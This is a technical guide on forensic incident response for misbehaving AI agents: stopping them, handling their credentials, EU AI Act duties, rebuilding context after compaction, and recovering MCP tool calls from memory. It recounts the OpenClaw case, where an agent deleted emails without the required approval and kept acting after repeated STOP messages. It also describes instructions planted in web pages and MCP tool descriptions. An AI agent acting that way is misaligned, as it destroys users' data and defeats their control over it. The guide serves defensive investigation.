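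AI Investigations allows the responder to type one request to stop, on the record, while taking other measures. Whether the agent complies is evidence. A typed request only adds text to the model's input, whereas an interrupt button may cancel the call to the model directly. Pressing the button may also discard a partial answer, so it helps to take a screenshot first.

If the responder later needs to question the model, they can load a copy of the history into a separate session with no tools, which leaves the original unchanged. Asking the same question several times will show how much the answers vary.

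### Cached credentials

A cached credential is a key, token or cookie that a program stores so it can use an account without asking the user each time. Many agents get theirs through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The service issues an access token, which the program sends with each request, and often a refresh token, which the program exchanges for new access tokens. The scope of the grant lists what the program may do.

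| Credential | Where it usually is | Common lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| API key | settings file, environment variable or secrets manager, and harness memory | until someone revokes it, unless it has an expiry date |
| OAuth access token | harness memory, and often a token file or the operating system's password store | often about an hour, though some services set no expiry |
| OAuth refresh token | usually with the access token | days to months; some services replace it at each use |
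| Temporary cloud-role credentials | memory of the program using them; the cloud machine's metadata service supplies new ones | 15 minutes to 12 hours for a typical Amazon role session |
| Browser cookie | the browser's profile on disk, or only its memory | from one browser session to a year or more |

Administrators can change most of these lifetimes, so the expiry time stored with the credential is better evidence than a typical lifetime, and it usually takes only a moment to copy.

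The table covers credentials that the agent's machine may hold. An MCP server often holds its own credentials for the service behind it, so clearing the harness's token file leaves that access in place. Cookies usually carry a person's whole login, so the service's log may attribute the agent's actions to that person. The responder will then need the browser's history or the agent's transcript to tell the agent's actions from the person's.

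#### What to revoke first

If the harness can use its refresh token to replace a revoked access token, the responder should revoke the whole grant, or at least the refresh token. Early on, the responder should also revoke any credential that can create others, such as an administrator's API key.

An administrator usually cannot cancel temporary cloud credentials one by one. On AWS, the administrator can instead add a rule that denies every session issued before a chosen time. If the agent's machine still has the role attached, it can get new credentials after that time, so the administrator should also detach the role.

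A signing key is more dangerous than a token because whoever holds it can create new valid tokens. Revoking the existing tokens doesn't prevent this, so the operator has to replace the key itself.

Revoking a shared API key may also stop unrelated systems. It is usually better to warn their owners quickly and revoke the key than to leave a harmful agent with access.

#### What to export before revoking

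Revocation is urgent, but it can remove useful evidence. A service's page of connected applications often shows each program's name, its scope, when the user granted access and when the program last used that access, but the entry may disappear after revocation. The audit log may still record the grant, but personal accounts often have no log that the user can export. Some OAuth services let a client look up a token's details, but after revocation the lookup may return only the token's inactive status.

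If the harm allows a minute or two, the responder should save the following:

- the connected-application page, including the scope and the dates of granting and last use
- each key's identifier, creation date and permissions, but not the secret itself
- the account's list of active sessions and devices
- forwarding rules, webhooks and keys that the agent may have created
- the audit log for the period of the incident, if the service can export it quickly

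AI Investigations suggests building the inventory of an agent's access from OAuth grant pages, configuration files and the operator's memory, then verifying it. Operators routinely underestimate how much access they have granted, so the list from memory is likely to be the shortest.

Some services let an administrator deactivate a key or suspend an application without deleting it, which blocks access but keeps the entry. During an incident, this is nearly always better than deletion. When the harm is spreading and deletion is the only option, the responder should delete the grant immediately and then save whatever the audit log still shows.

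#### Recording a secret by its hash

An investigator needs to know which credential the agent used, but rarely needs the working secret. A hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the secret, can identify the credential instead. If the same token later turns up in a log or on another machine, its hash will match. With a standard method such as SHA-256, recovering a long random token from its hash is impractical.

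A line break at the end of the file changes the credential's hash, so the notes should say exactly which characters the responder hashed. It is better to have the hashing program read the secret from a file, because typing it into a command may leave a copy in the shell's history. Beside the hash, the responder should note the credential's type, where it was, its expiry time and the account it belongs to. The last four characters can help too, because many services display them.

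Two kinds of credential need different treatment:

- An attacker can guess a short password from its hash by trying many candidates. The responder can record the account name alone, or use a keyed hash and store the key separately.
- Many signed tokens have three parts, and anyone can read the first two, which may give the issuer, account, scope and expiry. The responder can save those two and discard the signature, without which a properly configured service will reject the token.

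An encryption key that opens other evidence, such as an encrypted disk, is an exception. The responder has to keep the key itself, under restricted access.

A copy of the agent's memory may contain every credential the harness was using, and hashing the copy doesn't remove them. Editing them out of the original copy would damage it as evidence, so the responder should revoke the credentials before sharing the copy with anyone. Brezinski and Killalea say that access to evidence should be extremely restricted and that it should be possible to detect unauthorised access.

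### When harm outweighs evidence

If anyone is at physical risk, AI Investigations puts safety before evidence with no exceptions. Its examples are agents connected to medical, vehicle or industrial systems, and agents in contact with vulnerable people. Equipment may depend on the agent, so the fastest way to stop it is not always the safest. A person may need to take over the controls before anyone freezes or kills the process.

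In other cases, the decision depends on how much harm the agent could do in another minute and how much evidence could be preserved in that time. Payments and permanent deletions usually justify stopping the agent at once, by the quickest means available. An agent that is filling a folder with useless drafts can run a little longer.

The playbook suggests watching the agent for 60 seconds before acting, if it is safe, because its actions are evidence. That is too long for many incidents, since an agent deleting ten emails a second would delete 600 in that time. Recording the screen while revoking access captures much of the same evidence without the delay.

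Killing an agent may also destroy less evidence than the responder fears. If the transcript on disk is up to date, the main loss is the unfinished step. Operators can check in advance how often the harness saves the transcript and who has the authority to kill an agent at night.

Some harm can be reversed only for a limited time, for example by restoring emails before the service empties the trash. The responder should export the list of deleted items before restoring them, since restoring an email usually removes both the email and its deletion date from that list.

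### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act limits how far some companies may change an AI system after a serious incident. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

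Under the current wording of the AI Act, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must investigate without delay. During that investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

AI Investigations turns this into a rule against patches, updates and configuration cleanup, and recommends following it everywhere. That is good practice but stricter than the law. Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities first, but does not require it to wait for their permission. It also allows an incomplete initial report, so a provider can notify them quickly.

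The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists changes that may count as alterations, including software updates, configuration changes, disabled monitoring tools and edited log files. Revoking a token at an outside service probably leaves the AI system unchanged. Killing a process that holds the only record of the agent's reasons is harder to classify, because under the draft it also matters whether a change affects the ability to reconstruct events. Article 73 restricts investigations but also requires corrective action, so it would be a poor reason to let harm continue. A provider that has to kill the process should record why and tell the authorities.

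It is less clear whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. The June 2026 playbook gives a start date of 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept that date for Article 73 but postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set most of their requirements. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

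Published summaries differ on whether incident reporting is delayed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the August 2026 date, while the law firm Pinsent Masons included incident reporting among the rules facing delay when lawmakers reached their provisional deal. The law firm's reading seems more workable, since Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that define them do not yet apply. The text does not say this directly, so a provider whose system is likely to qualify as high-risk should take legal advice before relying on the delay.

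Many existing agents may stay outside the rules even after 2027. The Omnibus exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Once the duty applies, some providers, mainly those that build both the agent and the model behind it, will report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

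## Capturing the context window

Once the agent can do no more harm, the context window is usually the first thing to capture. The current window is easy to copy while the session is open, but its earlier contents are harder to reconstruct because harnesses remove text as the agent works and few keep a copy of each request.

### What one request contains

| Part of the request | What it holds | Where a copy may survive |
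|---|---|---|
| System prompt | the harness's general instructions to the model | the harness's code or settings; few harnesses save the text as sent |
| Tool definitions | each tool's name, description and parameters | the harness's code, the MCP servers' current lists, sometimes a log |
| Injected files | rule files, user profile, memory notes | the files on disk, in their present version |
| Message history | the user's messages, the model's replies and tool calls | the transcript |
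| Tool results | file contents, command output, web pages | the transcript |
| Retrieved text | passages from a vector store or memory search | the transcript, if the retrieval was a tool call; otherwise perhaps nowhere |

Most of this text comes from tools. In the Claude Code sessions that Mason measured, all from one heavy user, tool results made up 79.4% of the conversation by size, the model's own text 12.7% and the user's text 7.9%. Each request also included definitions of 18 tools, about 15,000 tokens at his measured ratio of bytes to tokens, although the median session used only three. An instruction such as "ask me first" may therefore be a dozen words among tens of thousands.

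In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) tested what eight agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) leave on disk when developers follow each one's documentation for saving sessions. Six saved a complete message history, but only two of those, Agno and InfiAgent, also saved the system prompt. CrewAI saved some data but no record of individual model calls, and SmolAgents saved nothing.

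When saving was turned off in five of the frameworks, none left any data on disk, and their agents answered about as accurately as before. An operator therefore can't tell from an agent's work that its records are missing, and has to check the setting before an incident.

### How text leaves the context

#### Compaction

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses and found that seven compact the history automatically when it reaches a set size. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the steps in Codex:

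1. The harness compares the session's token count with a threshold that sits below the model's limit.
2. Once the count passes the threshold, the harness sends the whole history to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it.
3. The model's summary replaces the history in later requests.

Other harnesses keep some messages in their original wording. The values below come from July 2026 releases and may change with any update, which is another reason to record the harness's version.

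| Harness | When it compacts | What it keeps or restores besides the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | within 13,000 tokens of the usable window | up to five files, within 50,000 tokens |
| Gemini CLI | at half the model's limit | the newest 30% of the history |
| Hermes | at about half the window | the first three messages and a recent stretch |
| Mistral Vibe | at a threshold in its settings | the user's earlier messages |
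| OpenCode | at the input limit, less room for the reply | the last two user turns |
| Pi | 16,384 tokens below the window | the newest 20,000 tokens |

The last column matters if the incident depends on something the user typed at the start. Mistral Vibe keeps that message word for word, and Hermes does too if it was one of the first three messages. In Pi, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an old instruction survives only if the summary includes it.

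A second compaction usually summarises the first summary along with newer messages, and *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that this loses more information. Its example is an agent that records a series of coin tosses and later has to look one up. Enough compactions will remove a toss that the agent needs. Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

A nearly complete summary can cause trouble too. According to *CliffCompaction* (2026), when most of the information is right, the model tends to continue without rereading the original files, so a small omission can affect everything that follows. The transcript may show no sign of confusion at the point where an instruction was lost.

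#### Truncation

Truncation deletes messages without summarising them. LangChain, a widely used framework, has a function that can drop the oldest messages when a conversation gets too long.

A harness may also truncate just before it compacts, because the request for a summary has to fit in the window as well. *FrogNano* (2026), on the training of a small coding model, gives the formula. The history that goes to the summariser can be at most

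*C* = *W* − *P* − 0.2*W*

tokens, where *W* is the window and *P* is the length of the summary instruction. The last term leaves room for the summary. With a window of 100,000 tokens and an instruction of 1,000, *C* is 79,000. If the history has reached 90,000 tokens, the harness drops at least 11,000 tokens of the oldest turns before it asks for the summary, so the summary cannot include anything from them. This harness does put the original task statement back afterwards. A correction that the user made in the second or third turn would have no such protection.

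#### Clearing old tool results

Many harnesses remove old tool results and keep the rest of the conversation. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that this works about as well as summarising. OpenCode has an optional version that keeps the newest 40,000 tokens of tool output and runs only if it can free more than 20,000.

Clearing makes planted instructions harder to find. If a web page contained an attacker's text, clearing removes the page from the context but leaves the model's reply, which may include a plan based on that text. The request that led to the harmful action may then not contain the attacker's text, so the responder has to look at an earlier request.

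#### The end of the session

When a session ends, the harness stops sending its history. The next session starts with the system prompt, the rule files and any saved notes. If the harness wrote a transcript, the conversation survives there. In Yu and colleagues' setup, SmolAgents kept the conversation only in memory, so it was lost when the process ended.

### How much one compaction removes

Suppose the window is 200,000 tokens, the system prompt and tool definitions take up 15,000, and the summary is 4,000 tokens long. With its settings, Pi compacts at 200,000 − 16,384 = 183,616 tokens.

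| Part of the context | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Older conversation | 148,616 | 0 |
| Summary | 0 | 4,000 |
| Newest conversation | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 183,616 | 39,000 |

After one compaction, the model's input no longer contains the original wording of 88% of the conversation. The session can then take in another 144,616 tokens before the next compaction. After the third compaction, the conversation will be about 458,000 tokens long, and the model will receive 20,000 of them, a little over 4%, in the original wording.

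Compaction removes less when the context window is smaller. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) measured 134 compactions in sessions with a small language model and a window of about 56,000 tokens. On average, each compaction shrank the conversation from 24,700 tokens to 11,400, including a 2,300-token summary. One session compacted seven times in a row.

In the same study, nearly all of the compactions ran in the background while the agent kept working, and another 19 summaries were ready only after the session's last turn, so they never took effect. A summary saved on disk therefore doesn't prove that the model received it, and its timestamp may not be when the context changed.

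None of this has to shorten the transcript. The *Compaction* page in the documentation for OpenClaw, an AI assistant, explains that the full conversation stays on disk and that compaction changes only what the model receives next. In the Pi example, the transcript would still hold all 458,000 tokens, plus the summaries. A responder can therefore read an instruction in the transcript that the model no longer had when it acted.

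Harnesses record compaction differently. OpenHands writes each compaction to its event log, so an investigator can replay them. Hermes closes the session and starts a new one that refers back to it, so a responder who exports only the current session will miss everything before the last compaction.

### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) looked for the traces that OpenClaw leaves on disk. They found that OpenClaw does not store the context it assembles for each request, so an investigator can only approximate that context from other records.

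The most direct of these is a prompt report in the session index. It can list the names of the available tools and the paths and lengths of the files that OpenClaw inserted into the context. But it omits the full tool descriptions, may be missing, and may describe only the latest state instead of the moment under investigation.

Some log entries list the tools that OpenClaw offered the model at the start of a run. They don't name the session, so the investigator has to match them by time. OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours when it starts, so restarting it the next day can erase these entries.

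Compaction entries in the transcript mark where the context changed. The transcript may also contain older versions of an inserted file, because it recorded the tool call and its content each time the agent read or edited the file. It does not record changes that a person made in a text editor.

Gruber and Hilgert examined one version of OpenClaw, from February 2026, on Linux and left out main memory and network traffic. OpenClaw's documentation now has a heading about downgrading after a "SQLite flip", so newer versions probably store sessions in a database, and the file locations may differ from those in the study.

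### Three ways to capture the context

#### Export the live session

The responder should take screenshots of the interface, save the terminal's full scrollback, and then use the harness's export function if it has one. They should check that the export command goes to the harness and not to the model as a message. If the interface shows how full the context is, the responder should record that too, since it indicates how close the session is to its next compaction.

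Screenshots alone are not enough because, for some models, OpenClaw shows the user only the final answer. The transcript can also contain the tool calls and reasoning.

A suspended harness cannot run an export, but the terminal window is a separate program, so its scrollback is usually still available. The responder should not resume the agent just to export the session, because the agent may continue its task or compact its history. A safer option is to copy the transcript, and the process's memory if possible, while the process is frozen.

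#### Copy the transcript

The transcript has to come from the machine where the harness runs. OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* warns that when someone uses the assistant remotely, the session files are on the remote host, and the files on the user's own Mac don't show what the program is using.

To rebuild the context later, the responder also needs the settings, the rule and memory files, and the exact version of the harness. These supply the parts of each request that are missing from the transcript, and they may change as soon as someone tries to fix the problem. In a harness like Hermes, the responder also needs to copy the earlier sessions in the chain.

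#### Log at the model gateway

A model gateway is a program that passes requests from the harness to the provider. It can save each request in full, including the system prompt and the tool definitions. Mason's proxy did this without changing the agent or the provider's interface. If a gateway edits requests, it should log the version it forwards.

A gateway log is the best record of the three, but the gateway usually has to be in place before the incident. Many harnesses read the provider's address only at startup, so adding a gateway afterward means restarting the agent, and the gateway would log only later requests.

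The logs are large but manageable. At Mason's averages, a request is about 340 KB of text and a session of 63 requests is about 21 MB. Most of that is repeated text, which a program can remove by storing each repeated block once. Yu and colleagues shrank saved sessions by a factor of 5 to 33 this way, and every restored file passed their checks. The operator should leave out the request headers, which contain the API key, and restrict access to the rest.

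#### The provider's own logs

The provider may hold a log of the requests it received, which would show any edits an intermediary made and perhaps the provider's own system message. AI Investigations estimates how long providers keep such logs but gives no source, so the responder should check the retention period in the contract. The preservation request should include the account, the time window, the model name and any request identifiers in the transcript.

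### Rebuilding the context at a chosen moment

If nobody logged the requests, the responder can approximate the context window from the transcript. The steps below follow the transcript format in OpenClaw's *session management compaction*, a February 2026 copy of its documentation. Other harnesses need the same steps with different field names.

1. Find the harmful tool call in the transcript. The context ends just before the model message that contains it.
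2. Follow the parent identifiers back from that point to the start of the session. This leaves out branches that the user abandoned.
3. Look for the latest compaction entry on that path. If there is one, keep its summary and the messages after the point it marks as the first kept, and set the older messages aside.
4. Remove entries that never reach the model, such as an extension's saved state. Keep messages that an extension inserted, even if the interface hid them from the user.
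5. Remove any tool results that the harness would have cleared by then. OpenClaw saves its compactions but not this clearing, so the responder has to work it out from the settings. If the settings leave doubt, keep one version with the results and one without.
6. Add the system prompt, the tool definitions and the inserted files, in the versions closest to the time of the incident.
7. Compare the length of the result with the number of input tokens that the provider reported for that call.
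8. Label each part as an exact copy, a reconstruction or a guess.

The comparison in step 7 is a useful check because OpenClaw saves the provider's token counts with each model message. The total must include tokens the provider read from its cache, which some providers list separately. For example, a call with 2,000 new input tokens, 1,000 written to the cache and 45,000 read from it totals 48,000. If the rebuilt context comes to 62,000 tokens, the model probably never received some of that text, and old tool results are the first thing to suspect. If it comes to 35,000, the rebuild is missing something, such as the tool definitions.

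Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence that rebuilding can work. They ran each of the six frameworks with a full history on three tasks, behind a proxy that logged every request. The conversation they rebuilt from disk matched the log in all 194 calls, including message order and tool call arguments. But they took the start and end of each call's history from the log. A responder without a log has to work out those boundaries, which compaction and clearing make hard to find. They also tested only the conversation, not the rest of the request.

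No capture method can recover a provider's hidden system message, or an edit that someone made to a rule file and then overwrote. Text that the harness retrieved and inserted without a tool call may have left no trace.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the model had to act as it did. Gruber and Hilgert repeatedly gave OpenClaw the same instructions under fixed conditions and got different traces. For example, a request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled task and sometimes an edit to a file of recurring chores. Running the rebuilt context many times in a copy of the agent with no live tools can show how often the model chooses the harmful action. If it does so in nearly every run, but rarely after the responder deletes one paragraph, that paragraph is a strong candidate for the cause. The test is weaker if the provider has changed the model since the incident.

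### Reasoning text

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the provider returns, which varies by provider and model. Some models return the full text, while flagship models such as Claude and Gemini, like OpenAI's in the Codex example, return only a summary and an encrypted block. Gruber and Hilgert still found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehensive and useful.

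The responder should save the encrypted blocks with the rest of the transcript, since the provider may be able to decrypt them if a court or regulator asks.

Reasoning text is also an unreliable account of why the model acted. Gruber and Hilgert cite two studies from 2025, one by researchers at Anthropic and one by an outside group, which found that reasoning models often leave out the cues that shaped their answers. A summary of the reasoning can omit even more. A planted instruction may have caused the action even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

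The reasoning text is more useful as a lead to check against the context. If it mentions permission to delete files, for example, the responder can search the rebuilt context for that permission. If the permission is there, it is a likely source of the claim. If it isn't, either the rebuilt context is incomplete or the model made the claim without any basis in its input.

### The key-value cache

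The key-value cache is in the memory of the accelerator, usually a graphics chip. For every token in the context, each layer of the model adds two lists of numbers to it, a key and a value. The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number × tokens

A large model might have 80 layers and store two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer for each token. At two bytes per number, that is about 328 KB per token. The key-value cache for a context of 82,000 tokens would then be about 27 GB, nearly 80,000 times the size of the text. Accelerator memory is scarce and expensive, so a provider has good reason to reuse the space quickly.

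Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect the cache to be overwritten within a request or between requests, though they give no measured times. Some of it clearly lasts longer, since the provider reused earlier computation for most of the input in Mason's sessions. But a customer cannot read the cache, and a provider that still has the request can recompute it.

Even when someone runs the model on their own machine, exporting the session is easier than capturing the cache and nearly always more informative. The exception is a system that shrinks the cache to save space. *Trained Agentic Context Management* mentions methods that drop tokens the model has given little attention. A request log could then contain an instruction that the model could no longer use, and only the cache or the software's own records would show that it had been dropped.

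### What compaction removed in the OpenClaw inbox case

The operator in the February 2026 inbox case was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, she wrote that she had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction and the agent lost her instruction.

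Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them.

The cause is also in dispute. A user on X suggested that the agent misbehaved because of other instructions telling it to be proactive. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had already deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed one. CoClaw, a site that reviewed the public record, found nothing in it that establishes her exact setup or independently confirms that compaction removed the instruction.

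Both explanations could be true. OpenClaw reinserts its standing files into the context, so an instruction in one of them would survive a compaction that removed a message typed in the chat. The agent would then still have had the instruction encouraging it to act, but not the message telling it to wait.

Yue's transcript could help show whether compaction explains the deletions. If OpenClaw worked as its documentation describes, the transcript holds her original message and the compaction entry, and killing the process did not erase them. If her message comes before the first kept entry and the summary doesn't mention waiting for approval, her explanation is probably right. If the summary does mention it, compaction alone cannot explain the deletions. The standing files from that day would show whether she had missed an instruction.

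Compaction also doesn't readily explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop. The screenshot Willison describes shows messages from her at 6:00, 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., the last reading "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent continued to issue commands. These were the newest messages in the conversation, and compaction normally removes the oldest.

OpenClaw can hold new messages in a queue while the agent is busy, so the model may not have received hers until later, or at all. The order of entries in the transcript would help show whether and when it did. If the model's next tool call comes after her message on the same path, the model probably had the instruction to stop and continued anyway. If her messages appear only after the last deletion, the problem was in the harness, and a better summary would not have stopped the agent.

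## Recovering tool calls and messages from process memory

If the harness didn't write a transcript, or someone has since deleted or altered it, a responder may still be able to rebuild the context from the conversation and tool calls left in the memory of the harness and the MCP servers it was using. The responder can copy that memory while the programs are running or suspended, but some of the record is usually gone by the time anyone looks.

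### When a memory copy is worth its cost

The responder should check the disk for transcripts first. Gruber and Hilgert found that transcripts were the richest source on an OpenClaw machine because they record reasoning and tool calls as well as messages. When a harness saves transcripts like these, copying its memory adds little unless an attacker had access to the machine and could have edited the transcripts.

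The provider is unlikely to have any missing history. *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) points out that a cloud service typically doesn't keep the history that a local application resends, though some interfaces keep limited state or logs. If the application keeps its history only in memory, that may be the only copy.

How much reaches the disk varies widely, even between programs that do the same job. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* compares three programs that run models on a user's own machine. The test used ten prompts per program on Windows and on Linux, followed by a clean shutdown and a search of the disk.

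| Program | Recovered from disk | Missing from disk |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | every prompt and response, with timestamps | nothing from the test |
| Ollama | every prompt typed at its command line | the responses, and prompts sent by other programs |
| llama.cpp | prompts included in the launch command | every prompt typed in interactive mode |

An agent normally reaches a local model through its API, so Ollama's prompt history would contain none of the agent's requests. LM Studio keeps a separate record of these requests. The same agent could therefore leave a full record or almost none, depending on which program served the model. For llama.cpp's interactive mode, the only source may be a live memory capture or the page file, where the operating system stores memory it has moved to disk. The experiment measured recovery from disk, so it doesn't show how many of the missing prompts investigators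 could have recovered from memory.

Memory can also hold things that a transcript leaves out, such as the full tool descriptions that an MCP server sent to the harness. An attacker who controls a server can hide instructions in these descriptions, so a responder who suspects a server may want to copy memory even when the transcript is intact.

### One process or the whole machine

| | One process | Whole machine |
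|---|---|---|
| Size | that program's memory, often a few hundred megabytes to a few gigabytes | all the installed memory |
| Time | usually under a minute | several minutes to more than an hour |
| Privileges | sometimes the same user account, often an administrator | an administrator, and on Linux often a module built for that exact kernel |
| Changes during the copy | few, because the tool normally freezes the process | many, unless the copy comes from outside a virtual machine |
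| What it misses | other programs, and the remains of programs that have ended | memory that the system has moved to disk |

For an agent that is still running or suspended, copying the memory of individual processes is usually the better choice. On Linux, the GNU debugger's `gcore` command pauses a process, writes its memory to a file and then resumes it. Windows Task Manager can write a similar file. On a Mac, system protections may block the copy. Ubuntu's default settings let a debugger attach only to programs it started, so the responder will need administrator rights there. The responder should write the file somewhere the agent cannot reach and, if the process was already suspended, check afterwards that it still is.

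An MCP server on the same machine runs as a separate process, often one that the harness started. Its memory may contain a message that the harness has already overwritten, so the responder should copy the memory of both processes. A message that one process has sent and the other hasn't yet read is in the operating system's own memory, so both copies may miss it.

#### What changes during a whole-machine copy

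A whole-machine image is the only option if the harness has already exited, and the better one if malware may have infected the machine. Most tools copy memory in order of physical address while the machine keeps running, so the last part of the image can be minutes newer than the first.

Oliveri and Balzarotti (2025), in *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps*, measured these inconsistencies by recording emulated computers and replaying every write. One computer had 4 GiB of memory and was running Ubuntu with a browser, an email program and office software. Ten images of its memory took an average of 9.18 minutes each, and the slowest took 17. At the average rate, imaging a laptop with 32 GB would take more than an hour, although real hardware may be faster.

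They also counted pointers, the addresses that link one piece of data to another. In images of idle systems, up to 14.6% of the kernel's pointers on Linux and 26.7% on Windows led to data that had changed during the copy. Analysis software follows these pointers to list the running programs and work out which memory belongs to each.

Sometimes the damage makes an image nearly useless for this kind of analysis. In *An Experimental Assessment of Inconsistencies in Memory Forensics*, Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling (2023) made 360 images of a running Linux system, and 102 of them had an empty process list. They examined 180 of the usable images and found that 80 had inconsistent records of a program's memory regions. This fault appeared in 54 of 60 images from a heavily loaded system and in none from an unloaded one. Suspending the agent's processes before the copy should therefore help if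 the agent is causing the load.

A plain text search still works on a damaged memory image. The investigator may find a command or a web address that way, but often won't know which program it belonged to.

#### Where to write the image

Saving an image of memory also changes its contents. In a test by Oliveri and Balzarotti on a machine with 1 GiB of memory, writing the image to an ordinary file on disk altered about 95% of the memory pages (4 KiB blocks). Sending it over the network altered only 488 of roughly 262,000 pages, but took about 50% longer than saving to a USB disk with the ext4 file system. Where the image is saved matters most when the harness has exited, because any data it left is in freed memory that the system is about to reuse.

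They recommend the network method, with a tool that runs inside the kernel. If the network is unavailable, they suggest an external disk formatted with ext4 or XFS. FAT32, which is popular with forensic analysts, gave the worst results among the ordinary file copies. In their comparison of two common Linux tools, Microsoft's AVML, which runs outside the kernel, caused nearly twice as many kernel writes as the kernel module LiME.

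The software that hosts a virtual machine can pause it and copy a consistent image, as the next section explains.

### How MCPRecon rebuilds tool calls

Satter, Salmon and colleagues (2026), in *With or Without Logs*, describe MCPRecon, a tool that recovers MCP messages from a memory image. MCP messages are easier to find than most data in memory because they have a fixed text format called JSON-RPC. Each request contains a version marker, a method name and usually an identifier, and the response repeats the identifier. MCPRecon works in eight steps:

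1. It finds the processes that may hold MCP messages. The investigator can supply a starting point, such as the editor or the agent, and the tool adds likely servers.
2. It extracts the parts of their memory where programs keep working data.
3. It searches those parts for markers such as `"jsonrpc"`, `tools/list` and `tools/call`.
4. It cuts out the text around each marker as a possible message.
5. It discards any text that isn't valid JSON, doesn't follow the JSON-RPC rules or has no MCP method or tool definition in it.
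6. It groups the surviving messages into sessions by process, closeness in memory and server.
7. It pairs each request with the response that has the same identifier.
8. It puts the pairs in order of identifier and lists the available tools, the calls, their arguments and their results.

Suppose the tool finds a `tools/call` request for a weather lookup with the identifier 4, and a response containing a forecast with the same identifier. Together they show that the server received the call and answered it. The request alone would show only that the harness had prepared the call.

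An investigator has to group messages by connection before pairing requests with responses, because different servers can use the same request identifiers. Two servers may each have handled a request numbered 4, so anyone pairing messages by hand should check that both came from the same connection.

A correctly formatted message could come from an old log that someone had opened in the editor. Satter and colleagues advise treating a result as strong only when its parts agree. For example, the arguments should fit the tool's definition, and the response should have the form the tool normally returns. They save the process ID and exact position of every message so that another examiner can check it.

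MCPRecon relies on Volatility 3, a widely used program for analysing memory images, to find processes and extract their memory. Gharaibeh and Baggili (2026) ran Volatility 3's Linux functions on 11 images, and 47 of the 417 runs failed. Their own rewrite of the program, which the paper introduces, completed every run. A responder should keep the original image and record the exact kernel version so that an investigator can try another tool later.

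The later steps need only the raw contents of memory, so the method should also work on a copy of a single process's memory. Satter and colleagues tested it only on images of a whole machine's memory.

The method also covers only MCP. A harness runs its built-in tools, such as the shell in Codex, without sending MCP messages, so an agent that deleted files through its shell may leave nothing for MCPRecon to find. The investigator can search the harness's memory for the command or for text from the conversation. Because the harness resends the history with every request, one intact request in memory could contain everything since the last compaction. Programs may store text in 8-bit or 16-bit form, so it is worth searching for both. A tool that rebuilt model requests automatically would help in more incidents than one limited to MCP, but MCPRecon doesn't do this.

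### What MCPRecon recovered

Satter and colleagues tested two clients, Codex and GitHub Copilot in VS Code, on an Ubuntu virtual machine with 8 GB of memory. They ran each client with three server setups: a small weather server over a local pipe, a weather server over HTTP, and Context7, a third-party server that looks up programming documentation.

Every arrangement received the same three prompts. The first asked for the list of tools, and the other two each needed a tool call. The researchers logged what happened and took an image after the third prompt. They then repeated this with all six arrangements on one machine and took a single image at the end.

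| Client and server | Prompts recovered, separate images | Prompts recovered, one image after all six |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, weather server by pipe | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Codex, weather server by HTTP | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codex, Context7 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Copilot, weather server by HTTP | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Copilot, weather server by pipe | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Copilot, Context7 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
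| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Satter and colleagues attribute the losses to ordinary memory reuse. As the clients kept working, they overwrote old messages with new data, and running several agents at once sped this up. A partly overwritten message may also fail the validation checks even though some of its text remains. The combined image yielded three of the six first prompts, four of the second and five of the third. This is consistent with older messages disappearing first, although the numbers are too small to settle it.

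The paper's conclusion that investigators can reliably reconstruct MCP activity from memory holds for the separate runs, but the combined run supports only the weaker claim that memory often preserves a good part of that activity.

#### A missing call may still have happened

Satter and colleagues warn against treating a missing message as evidence that the agent never made the call. A short calculation shows how little a missing message proves. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the agent did or did not make a call, and that memory preserves two-thirds of real calls, as in the combined test. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the call happened is

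(0.5 × 1/3) / (0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5) = 0.25

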